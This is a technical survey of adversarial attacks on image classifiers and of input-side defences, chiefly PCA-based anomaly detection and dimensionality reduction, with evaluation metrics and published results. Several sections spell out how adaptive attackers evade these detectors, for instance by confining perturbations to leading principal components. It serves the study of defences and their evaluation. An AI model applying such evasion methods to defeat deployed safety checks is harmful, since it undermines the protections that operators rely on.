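# Input validation and preprocessing defences for neural networks: PCA-based anomaly detection and JPEG compression

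## Adversarial inputs and defences placed in front of a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice. Many defences alter the model. Others leave the model unchanged and either check each input for signs of tampering or process every input to try to remove it. The standard example of checking is anomaly detection with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of data varies most and least. JPEG compression is the standard example of processing.

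Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits and written Z(x), into probabilities f(x) that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. A loss function J(x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is on an image whose true class is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

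Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. To raise the loss, the attacker brightens pixels where the entry is positive and darkens them where it is negative.

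The difference between the adversarial example x′ and the original x is the perturbation, δ = x′ − x. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap in a different picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε and require the norm of δ to stay within it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value at once by up to ε. A common L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly, and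 use them because earlier work had.

The experiments repeatedly use three image collections: MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). Results on MNIST often do not hold on the other two.

### The standard attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

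x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. To see why this works, suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, so small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

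FGSM costs a single backward pass through the network, but it trusts the gradient at x to hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same scheme from random starting points, under its general name of projected gradient descent (PGD):

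xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but nearly the same loss, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

FGSM and PGD try to maximise the model's loss within a fixed perturbation budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. For a two-class linear classifier with score w·x + b, this is the shortest step to the decision boundary, −(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖². A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the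 label changes. Its perturbations were roughly a fifth the size of FGSM's, and the ratio was even smaller on ImageNet. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack (C&W below) also seeks a small perturbation, but by direct optimisation. For a target class t that the attacker wants the model to output, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

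The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second compares the target class's logit with the highest of the others, and it falls as the target's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. With κ = 0, the target's logit only has to exceed the others. A larger κ makes the model more confident in its mistake but requires a larger perturbation, and the resulting examples are more likely to fool other models too. A binary search picks the constant c, which balances the two terms.

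These attacks differ greatly in strength. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests with randomly chosen target classes, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, its iterated form on 99%, and their own C&W attacks on 100%. When any wrong class counted as success, DeepFool needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.91 and C&W needed 0.32. FGSM is therefore a weak attack, DeepFool is moderate, and PGD and C&W are strong. Stopping FGSM is weak evidence that a defence works, but many early papers on detection and preprocessing tested little beyond it.

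### Rejecting an input or transforming it

A defence that leaves the model f unchanged can take one of two forms. A detector computes a score D(x) for how suspicious an input x looks and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. An input transformation g alters every input, clean or adversarial, and the model classifies the result, so the prediction becomes f(g(x)). The transformation is useful only if g(x) stays close enough to x that the model still recognises ordinary images.

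A detector rejects inputs from some honest users, and the system needs some way to handle the inputs it rejects. A transformation slightly degrades every image, including the large majority that nobody has tampered with. *MagNet* (2017) combines a detector for inputs far from normal data with a "reformer" that moves the remaining inputs slightly closer to that data. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes an attack that bypassed this defence within months.

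The appeal of both designs is clearest in comparison with the main alternative, adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples. In Mądry and colleagues' version, every training step runs PGD against the current model, then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. They found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and their best CIFAR-10 model classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

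An operator can place a preprocessing step in front of a model that someone else trained, without changing its weights, and JPEG software is fast and widely available. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) call such defences "model-agnostic" and also argue for them on the grounds that defences built into the model tend to assume a particular kind of attacker, such as one who minimises a particular norm. They acknowledge that no model-agnostic defence had yet proved very effective.

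### The off-manifold hypothesis

Both designs rest on the same hypothesis about where adversarial examples lie. Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, since an array of random values looks like static. They are usually pictured as a thin curved sheet, or manifold, in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) hypothesise that adversarial examples lie off this sheet and work because training gives the network no reason to behave sensibly there.

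If the sheet were flat, a perturbation could be split into a part that runs along it and a part perpendicular to it. A detector can measure the perpendicular part, which should be close to zero for clean images. Projecting the input back onto the sheet removes that part and leaves the other. If the whole perturbation is perpendicular, the detector measures all of it and the projection restores the original image exactly. Nobody knows how to describe the sheet of natural images well enough to project onto it, so practical defences use substitutes. Dziugaite and colleagues proposed the set of JPEG images, reasoning that most image collections consist of JPEG files to begin with. They added that they did not understand why compression reversed the perturbations it did.

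Some evidence supports the view that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold and that adversarial examples leave it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class occupy only about 20 of 3,072 dimensions, while the inputs that a standard network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence occupy about 3,060. The network is therefore confident even in regions that contain no natural images. On these figures, less than 1% of the squared length of a random perturbation would lie along the manifold. Experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.

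But an attacker does not choose directions at random. The defences depend on adversarial examples being unable to stay on the data manifold, and this evidence shows only that they usually leave it when the attack does not constrain them to stay. The same 2018 experiments also found adversarial examples on an approximation of the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a cleaner test on artificial data, points on spheres, where the manifold is known exactly. The attack is PGD, modified to rescale the point to its original distance from the centre after each step, so that the point never leaves the data's surface or its true class. This attack still found errors. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that kept approximately to the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

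For photographs, it is hard to tell whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, because deciding whether a single image lies on it is an unsolved problem. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) makes this point and notes the poor record of defences that depend on the off-manifold hypothesis. The attack in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) suppresses the off-manifold part of a perturbation while building it, so that the result fools unfamiliar models more reliably within the same perturbation budget. It does this by resizing and by reducing the number of brightness levels, both of which had been proposed as defences.

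### What the attacker knows

How well a defence appears to work can vary greatly with what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the model without knowing that a defence is present. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows both the model and the defence in full, including their parameters.

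Papers on input transformations often use different terms. Guo and colleagues' "gray-box" attacker has the model's full weights but is unaware of the transformation, and so has zero knowledge of the defence. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term more strictly, for an attacker who also knows the defence, but not the outcome of any randomness in it at run time.

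An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker facing a detector adds a term to the loss to find inputs that both fool the model and score as clean. If the defence is a transformation g placed in front of the model f, the attacker optimises through f(g(x)) rather than f(x). BPDA and EOT, two techniques from Athalye and colleagues, supply a usable gradient even when g is not differentiable or is random. An attacker with limited knowledge of the defence can train a substitute defence on similar data, break it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

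A detector can be much less effective against an attacker who takes it into account. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 was a second neural network trained to tell altered MNIST digits from clean ones. It caught 98% of C&W examples when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account evaded it every time with perturbations only about 10% larger.

Zero-knowledge results are still useful, since a defence that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against an informed one. But success against an unaware attacker is little evidence of security. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

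### How researchers score a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the resulting figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are reported with it.

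A higher attack success rate means a weaker defence, but papers define the rate differently. Guo and colleagues measure the share of all predictions that the attack changed, including those that were already wrong. Others count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, or only cases where the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. If the defence includes a detector, an attack should count as successful only if it also evades the detector.

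A detector is evaluated by its true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it rejects by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. When Carlini and Wagner tested detectors of the kind just described on CIFAR-10, the detectors had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial examples, a false positive rate that would make the system close to unusable.

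The AUROC summarises a detector's performance in one number. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would accept, and does not depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean inputs. Its AUROC would be very high, but about ten of every eleven inputs it rejected would be clean.

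## Detecting altered images by their minor principal components

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Photographs therefore differ greatly from one another in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. An attack that follows the classifier's gradient is not constrained to preserve this pattern of variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients in the directions along which clean images hardly vary, and they built a detector that uses only these coefficients.

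### From pixels to a score

The detector needs clean training images but no adversarial ones. The defender first writes each image as a vector of n numbers and subtracts the average training image μ, which centres the data on zero. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix C, an n by n table whose entry in row i and column j measures how pixels i and j vary together. PCA decomposes this matrix as

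C = UΣUᵀ

The columns u₁, …, uₙ of U are the principal components, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the variances of the training data along these components in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. The last components, which have the smallest variances, are the minor components.

For a new image x, the coefficient uᵢᵀ(x − μ) is the image's distance from the average along component i. Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data:

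zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ) / √λᵢ

Suppose the data have only three components, with variances 100, 4 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 10, 2 and 0.1. If an attacker moves an image by 0.5 along the first component, its whitened coefficient changes by 0.05. The same move changes the coefficient by 0.25 along the second component and by 5 along the third. All three perturbations have the same L2 norm, but only the third stands out, because clean images almost never lie five standard deviations from the average.

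The score is the variance of the whitened coefficients from some position m to the end:

D(x) = Var(zₘ, …, zₙ)

This variance is computed across the coefficients of a single image, whereas each λ is a variance across many images. The score should be near 1 for a typical clean image. An operator could set the threshold at the score that, for example, 1% of held-out clean images exceed. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the AUROC instead of fixing a threshold.

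### Results against attackers who ignored the detector

They tested the score on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 images. One set of adversarial images came from FGSM with a step of 10/255, and another from an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen class, and they kept an image only if the classifier gave that class a probability above 50%.

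| Dataset | Values per image | Coefficients in the score | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterative attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 10,000th to last | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th to last | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 784 | 700th to last | 100% | 100% |

On every dataset, all the FGSM images scored more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On MNIST the distance was more than 10 billion standard deviations, and a number that large usually results from dividing by something close to zero.

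### The border pixels of MNIST

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used their own attack to find a nearby adversarial example for each MNIST test digit, then compared the average absolute size of each principal-component coefficient on clean and adversarial digits. The averages did not differ for the leading components but differed greatly for the late ones. On MNIST, the detector therefore catches attacks that are not designed to evade it.

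The explanation is that MNIST's makers centred each digit in a 28 by 28 frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. PCA gathers these pixels into the last components, and Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of the 784 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. These 74 are among the 85 components whose coefficients the score uses on MNIST. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance that small means that whitening multiplies any change along these components by more than 10 trillion. Typical attacks brighten some border pixels slightly, because the loss doesn't penalise it, and whitening turns these slight changes into a very large score.

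The signal therefore comes from a quirk of the dataset, not from a general property of adversarial examples. A rule that rejected every digit with a grey pixel at the border would probably do about as well without PCA. An attacker who knows this can leave the border pixels unchanged to avoid detection.

Carlini and Wagner then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, and found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They concluded that the defence is specific to MNIST. Their statement that adversarial examples put more weight on the "larger" principal components can confuse readers of the original paper. They mean the components with larger index numbers, which have the smallest variances.

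### Two findings on CIFAR-10

An AUROC of 92.8% and "no detectable difference" look like a contradiction, but the two groups used different attacks and different measurements.

The size of the perturbation matters most. Whitening is linear, so doubling a perturbation doubles its whitened coefficients and quadruples their variance. An FGSM step of 10/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 2.17. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the same iterative step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel recorded an average L2 norm of 0.43. Carlini and Wagner's attack on their undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average of only 0.169. If all three perturbations had the same direction, the FGSM perturbation would add about 25 times as much variance to the score as the iterative one, and the C&W perturbation would add less than a sixth as much as the iterative one.

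The stopping rules explain part of the gap in size. Hendrycks and Gimpel required a probability above 50% for the target class, while the low-confidence C&W attack stops as soon as the target class has the highest score. The networks also differed, and the directions of the perturbations may have too, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

The measurements were also different. Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each component over the whole test set, whereas the detector uses the variance of the whitened coefficients within each image. A small rise spread over hundreds of components might be invisible in the averages but still add up in the variance. Neither paper gives the AUROC of the original score against C&W examples on CIFAR-10, so the claim that the detector is useless there, even against an unaware attacker, is slightly stronger than the published evidence supports. The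 evidence does support the claims that the signal shrinks with the perturbation and that a stronger attack produces a smaller perturbation.

### Perturbations confined to the leading components

An attacker who knows about the detector can do better than keep the perturbation small. Suppose the attacker builds the perturbation only from the first k components, with k smaller than m, where the score begins:

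δ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ

For any component uⱼ with j ≥ m, the coefficient of the adversarial image is

uⱼᵀ(x + δ − μ) = uⱼᵀ(x − μ) + a₁uⱼᵀu₁ + … + aₖuⱼᵀuₖ = uⱼᵀ(x − μ)

The extra terms vanish because the components are perpendicular, so uⱼᵀuᵢ = 0 whenever i and j differ. Every coefficient in the score therefore stays the same, and D(x + δ) = D(x) however large the aᵢ are. No threshold can separate the adversarial image from the clean image it came from, because both get the same score.

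An attacker can find such a perturbation with a small change to an ordinary attack, by optimising the k numbers aᵢ instead of the pixels. The gradient with respect to aᵢ is uᵢᵀ∇ₓJ. Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 can push the perturbation out of the leading components, but the attacker can enforce both constraints together or accept a small rise in the score that stays below the threshold.

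The restriction leaves most directions available. The score ignores the first 2,499 of 3,072 components (81%) on CIFAR-10, the same share on Tiny-ImageNet, and 89% on MNIST.

The size of the perturbation needed to evade the detector depends on where the classifier is sensitive. Let q be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the leading components. If the classifier is roughly linear near x, an attack restricted to those components needs an L2 perturbation 1/√q times as large as an unrestricted attack does. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions on CIFAR-10, q would be 0.81 and the perturbation would grow by only 11%. If 90% of the squared length lay in the minor components, the perturbation would have to be about three times as large, which would make evasion harder but still possible.

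Carlini and Wagner confirmed experimentally that they could produce adversarial examples that change only the first k components and evade the detector. They did this on MNIST, against a stricter defence in which the classifier receives only the leading components.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove a related result for the more common PCA anomaly score, the reconstruction error. To compute it, the defender keeps the leading coefficients, rebuilds the input from them and measures the squared difference from the original. Any input that lies entirely within the leading components has an error of zero, however far it is from the training examples, so the detector can miss extreme anomalies. The paper also shows that linear autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) have the same problem, and finds it experimentally in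 nonlinear ones.

### Why the first evasion attempt failed

Hendrycks and Gimpel had in fact tried to evade their own detector, and mostly could not. They took the iterative attack and added two terms to its loss, known as logarithmic barriers:

−log(μ_D + σ_D − D(x′)) − log(D(x′) − μ_D + σ_D)

Here μ_D and σ_D are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean images. Each term grows without limit as the score approaches one edge of the band within one standard deviation of the mean, which should keep the search inside the band. On MNIST the search produced no adversarial digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the randomly chosen images. The researchers did not try it on Tiny-ImageNet, where they relied on someone else's code that was hard to adapt.

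Carlini and Wagner later found undetected adversarial digits on the same dataset where the barrier method had found none. The earlier test had therefore shown only that one search failed, which was weaker evidence for the detector than it had seemed.

There are several likely reasons. On MNIST, changing even one border pixel throws the score far outside the band, where the logarithm is undefined. A search with fixed steps of 1/255 therefore has almost no chance of staying inside the band unless it excludes those pixels. The band was also stricter than a working detector would be, because an attacker only has to stay below a detector's threshold, not match the clean average. If clean scores were normally distributed, a threshold with 5% false positives would sit 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, while about a third of clean images would fall outside the band.

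Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with a different detector, which measures how much a network's answers vary when some of its units are switched off at random. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from their first attack, because the attack's loss varied over too many orders of magnitude for any constant c to balance it against the size of the perturbation. After they rewrote the loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

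Hendrycks and Gimpel expected that future attacks might bypass all of their detectors, but argued that evasion would at least force an attacker to make larger changes to the image. They measured this for another of their detectors, which examines the softmax probabilities. Evading it raised the average L2 norm of the changes on CIFAR-10 from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, depending on how tight the constraint was. They therefore suggested combining several detectors. However, those figures come from one particular search method, and a better one could find smaller changes that still evade the detector.

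### Later detectors built on PCA

The original method does not scale easily to full-sized photographs. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its covariance matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, avoided this by running PCA on each image separately, with its 224 rows as the data points. They rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components, starting with all 224, and ran the classifier on each version. The detector records the number of components k at which the predicted class changes and a class probability p at that point. A second, simple classifier then uses only k and p to separate clean from adversarial images.

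They tried three attacks, including C&W and DeepFool, on three ImageNet networks, with 100 adversarial images for each combination. The average detection rate was 93.4% when they trained the detector on one combination and tested it on the others. The attacker had full access to the network but did not try to evade the detector.

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with more attacks in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries* and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". Their version classified 99% of test images correctly for the C&W attack. Accuracy was 64% to 84% for FGSM, depending on the size of the perturbation and the type of classifier, and 58.5% to 82.5% for PGD.

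This order is the reverse of what the original detector would suggest, since FGSM was its easy case. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score grows with the perturbation, and FGSM makes large perturbations. The per-image method instead responds to how easily the label flips. A low-confidence C&W example sits just past the decision boundary, usually with the true class in second place, so removing a little detail is enough to move it back across. In Gupte and colleagues' tests on one network, the first new label was correct for every C&W image. An attacker could push the example further past the boundary by raising κ, the confidence setting of the C&W attack. Gupte and colleagues suspected that an informed attacker could bypass the method but did not test this.

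Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, also looked for labels that flip easily, but used the minor principal components of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset. Their detector adds random noise to the last 1,000 of an image's 3,072 coefficients, rebuilds the image and runs the classifier again. It does this up to 25 times and flags the image if the label changes. It detected 97.1% of C&W examples at a false positive rate of 4.56%, but only 84.0% of PGD examples and 79.3% of FGSM examples at similar false positive rates.

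Yadav and colleagues point out that their method withstands an attack that broke a simpler PCA defence. But they ran the standard C&W attack on the classifier, with no term in its loss for their detector. A serious test would raise the attack's confidence parameter κ, or use EOT to average gradients over the random noise, so that the adversarial label survives most draws.

Adaptive tests of recent PCA-based detectors are hard to find. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies PCA to similarities between images and captions rather than to pixels. It measures these similarities with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The detector compares an image with ten captions, such as "An image with noise", and uses PCA on 200 clean images to combine the ten similarities into one score. It uses the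 first principal component, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel used the last ones.

Across four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, the detector's AUROC was between 93.8% and 99.6% for FGSM but between 62.8% and 86.3% for C&W. Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to how the perturbations look. Those from FGSM resemble random noise, while those from C&W and DeepFool follow the edges in the image. All seven attacks in their experiments targeted only the classifier. An attacker could also add the detector's score directly to the loss, because CLIP has usable gradients.

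Other recent work gives little reason to expect that PCA would pass such a test. *FABLE* (2025) describes an attack on weather-forecasting models and tests three standard anomaly detectors on it, one of them based on PCA. All three did worse against this attack than against older ones, and the paper recommends more sophisticated methods than PCA. *AD²* (2026), on attacks against self-driving systems, covers a nonlinear form of PCA among its detection methods and warns that attackers may use public knowledge of such methods to design better attacks.

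PCA-based defences also depend on the quality of the data used to fit the components. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses leading principal components to protect radio-network controllers against backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. With components fitted to trusted data, the method recovered 99.9% of the performance lost to one attack. When 10% of the fitting data were contaminated, recovery fell to zero because the components for normal data then included the attacker's directions. On the same kind of attack, the method's detection score had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6.

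Tests of other kinds of detector differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) trains small auxiliary networks on a classifier's internal features, and its tests include attacks made with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a network's output before and after preprocessing, but they assume the attacker does not know about the defence, and they use only FGSM attacks. PCA is still used to find unusual images when nobody is trying to hide them. *SubspaceAD* (2026), for example, fits PCA to features from a few normal images and flags whatever the leading components cannot reconstruct.

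### How many alarms are real

Even if no attacker ever adapts, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If a share π of inputs are adversarial, and the detector has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks but also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of its 50,085 alarms, or about 0.2%, would be real. The percentage is almost the same with Yadav and colleagues' figures for C&W, a 97.1% detection rate and a 4.56% false positive rate.

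When only about one input in 10,000 is altered, raising the detection rate barely helps because most alarms are false. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, a stricter standard than many papers meet. Even if a detector caught 90% of altered inputs at that false positive rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it could flag only about one clean input in 11,000.

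Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of the issue, and alongside the AUROC they reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. This area was 91.2% for the iterative attack on CIFAR-10. But half of their test images were adversarial, since guessing would have scored 50%, and precision measured on such a mixture does not carry over to a system where attacks are rare. The usual CIFAR-10 test set is also too small to estimate a very low false-alarm rate. It has 10,000 images, so a detector that flagged one clean input in 11,000 would be expected to raise about one false alarm on the whole set.

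## Discarding minor components, and principal components inside the network

A defender can also use PCA to restrict the classifier's input to the first K principal components of each image, so that a perturbation along any other component has no effect on the output. The attacker then has to perturb the first K components, which the defender hopes will take a larger and more visible change. The defence rejects no inputs, so it raises no false alarms, but it may reduce accuracy on clean images.

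### Training a classifier on the leading components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, describe two forms of this defence. In the coefficient form, the classifier's input is the list of K coefficients, U_Kᵀ(x − μ), where U_K holds the first K columns of U. In the projection form, the defender uses those coefficients to rebuild an image of the original size:

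x̂ = μ + U_K U_Kᵀ(x − μ)

The coefficients and the rebuilt image hold the same information, but a convolutional network needs the image because it slides small filters over neighbouring pixels, and adjacent coefficients in a list are not spatial neighbours. With either form, Bhagoji and colleagues train a new classifier on the reduced data, so their defence can't simply be added as a preprocessing step to a model that is already trained.

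Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with score w·x + b. An image's coefficient along component i is typically about √λᵢ in size. For every component to influence the score equally, the weight on component i must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a useful component with little variance gets a large weight. DeepFool takes the shortest step to the decision boundary, which runs along w and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so the step lies mostly in the components with large weights.

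Suppose a classifier gives weights of 0.1 and 10 to two components with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, respectively. An image one standard deviation above the average along both gets 1 from each, for a score of 2. Since ‖w‖ is about 10, a perturbation of length 0.2 can bring the score to zero. If the defender drops the second component, the score halves to 1, but ‖w‖ falls to 0.1, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 10, which is 50 times as long.

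Bhagoji and colleagues found roughly this pattern on MNIST in a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between classes. Many components with very low variance had large weights. The main exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it separates the classes best.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could make the undefended SVM misclassify 99% of digits. With K = 80, an attacker unaware of the defence succeeded on only 2%, but one who knew about it succeeded on almost 20%. The defence reduced clean accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6%. An attacker can easily exploit knowledge of the defence because the transformation is a matrix multiplication, so they can compute the exact gradient through it.

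The gains were smaller for a fully connected neural network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. With K = 40, the L2 perturbation C&W needed to fool the network on 90% of digits rose from 1.5 to 2.16, an increase of 44%. Clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7%.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer version, which multiplies each coefficient by a power of its standard deviation instead of discarding the minor components. Attacks using a single gradient step with an L2 norm of 1.5 succeeded 34% of the time against this version, 39% when the minor components were discarded, and 72% with no defence. They expected both versions to increase the size of the perturbations attacks need, but not to stop attacks completely.

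### The choice of baseline

Carlini and Wagner tested the coefficient form by training 26 fully connected networks on MNIST, with K ranging from 9 to 784. Networks with fewer than 25 components lost accuracy, while those with more classified at least 97% of clean digits correctly. The network with K = 25 was the hardest to attack, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the network that kept all 784 components.

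Despite this seemingly substantial improvement, the K = 25 model was easier to attack than almost any standard convolutional network with no defence. The convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5% on clean digits.

Fully connected networks might be easier to attack than convolutional ones, so Carlini and Wagner also tested PCA with the architecture held fixed. They trained a convolutional network on images rebuilt from the leading components. It reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues also report only a marginal gain on a convolutional network, and suggest that PCA removes some of the local information that convolutional layers use.

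Their results for the SVM show the same problem with the baseline. With K = 40, the perturbation needed for an 87% misclassification rate rose nearly sixfold, from 0.3 to 1.75. But their undefended neural network required a perturbation of 1.5 for a 90% rate, and it classified 97.5% of clean digits correctly, against 89% for the defended SVM. Replacing the SVM with a small neural network would have provided about as much robustness as the defence, and much better accuracy.

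Comparing a model with and without a defence isolates the defence's effect. To decide whether to use it, a defender also needs to compare the defended model with the best undefended model available. On MNIST, fully connected networks perform better with dimensionality reduction than without it, but they do not outperform the best undefended model.

### Components of a single image

Jere and colleagues' detector computes principal components from the rows of a single image, then removes them one at a time until the predicted class changes. Each row of an ImageNet image has 672 values, so the covariance matrix has about 450,000 entries, far fewer than PCA on the whole dataset would need.

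The detector runs the classifier after each removal, so a single image can require more than 200 runs. Jere and colleagues note that small images have too few rows for the method to work well. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has only 32 rows.

Computing components from the input itself also gives the attacker some control over them, because the perturbation is part of the data that determines them. With dataset-wide PCA, the components are fixed before the attack begins. The published tests used only attacks on the classifier, so it is unknown how much an attacker could gain from this control.

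### A cascade of detectors on hidden layers

PCA can also be applied to a network's features, the values its hidden layers compute from an image. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, began with the first fully connected layer of VGG, an ImageNet network, and compared 50,000 clean images with 4,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial images varied less than the clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some coefficients were five or ten standard deviations from the average.

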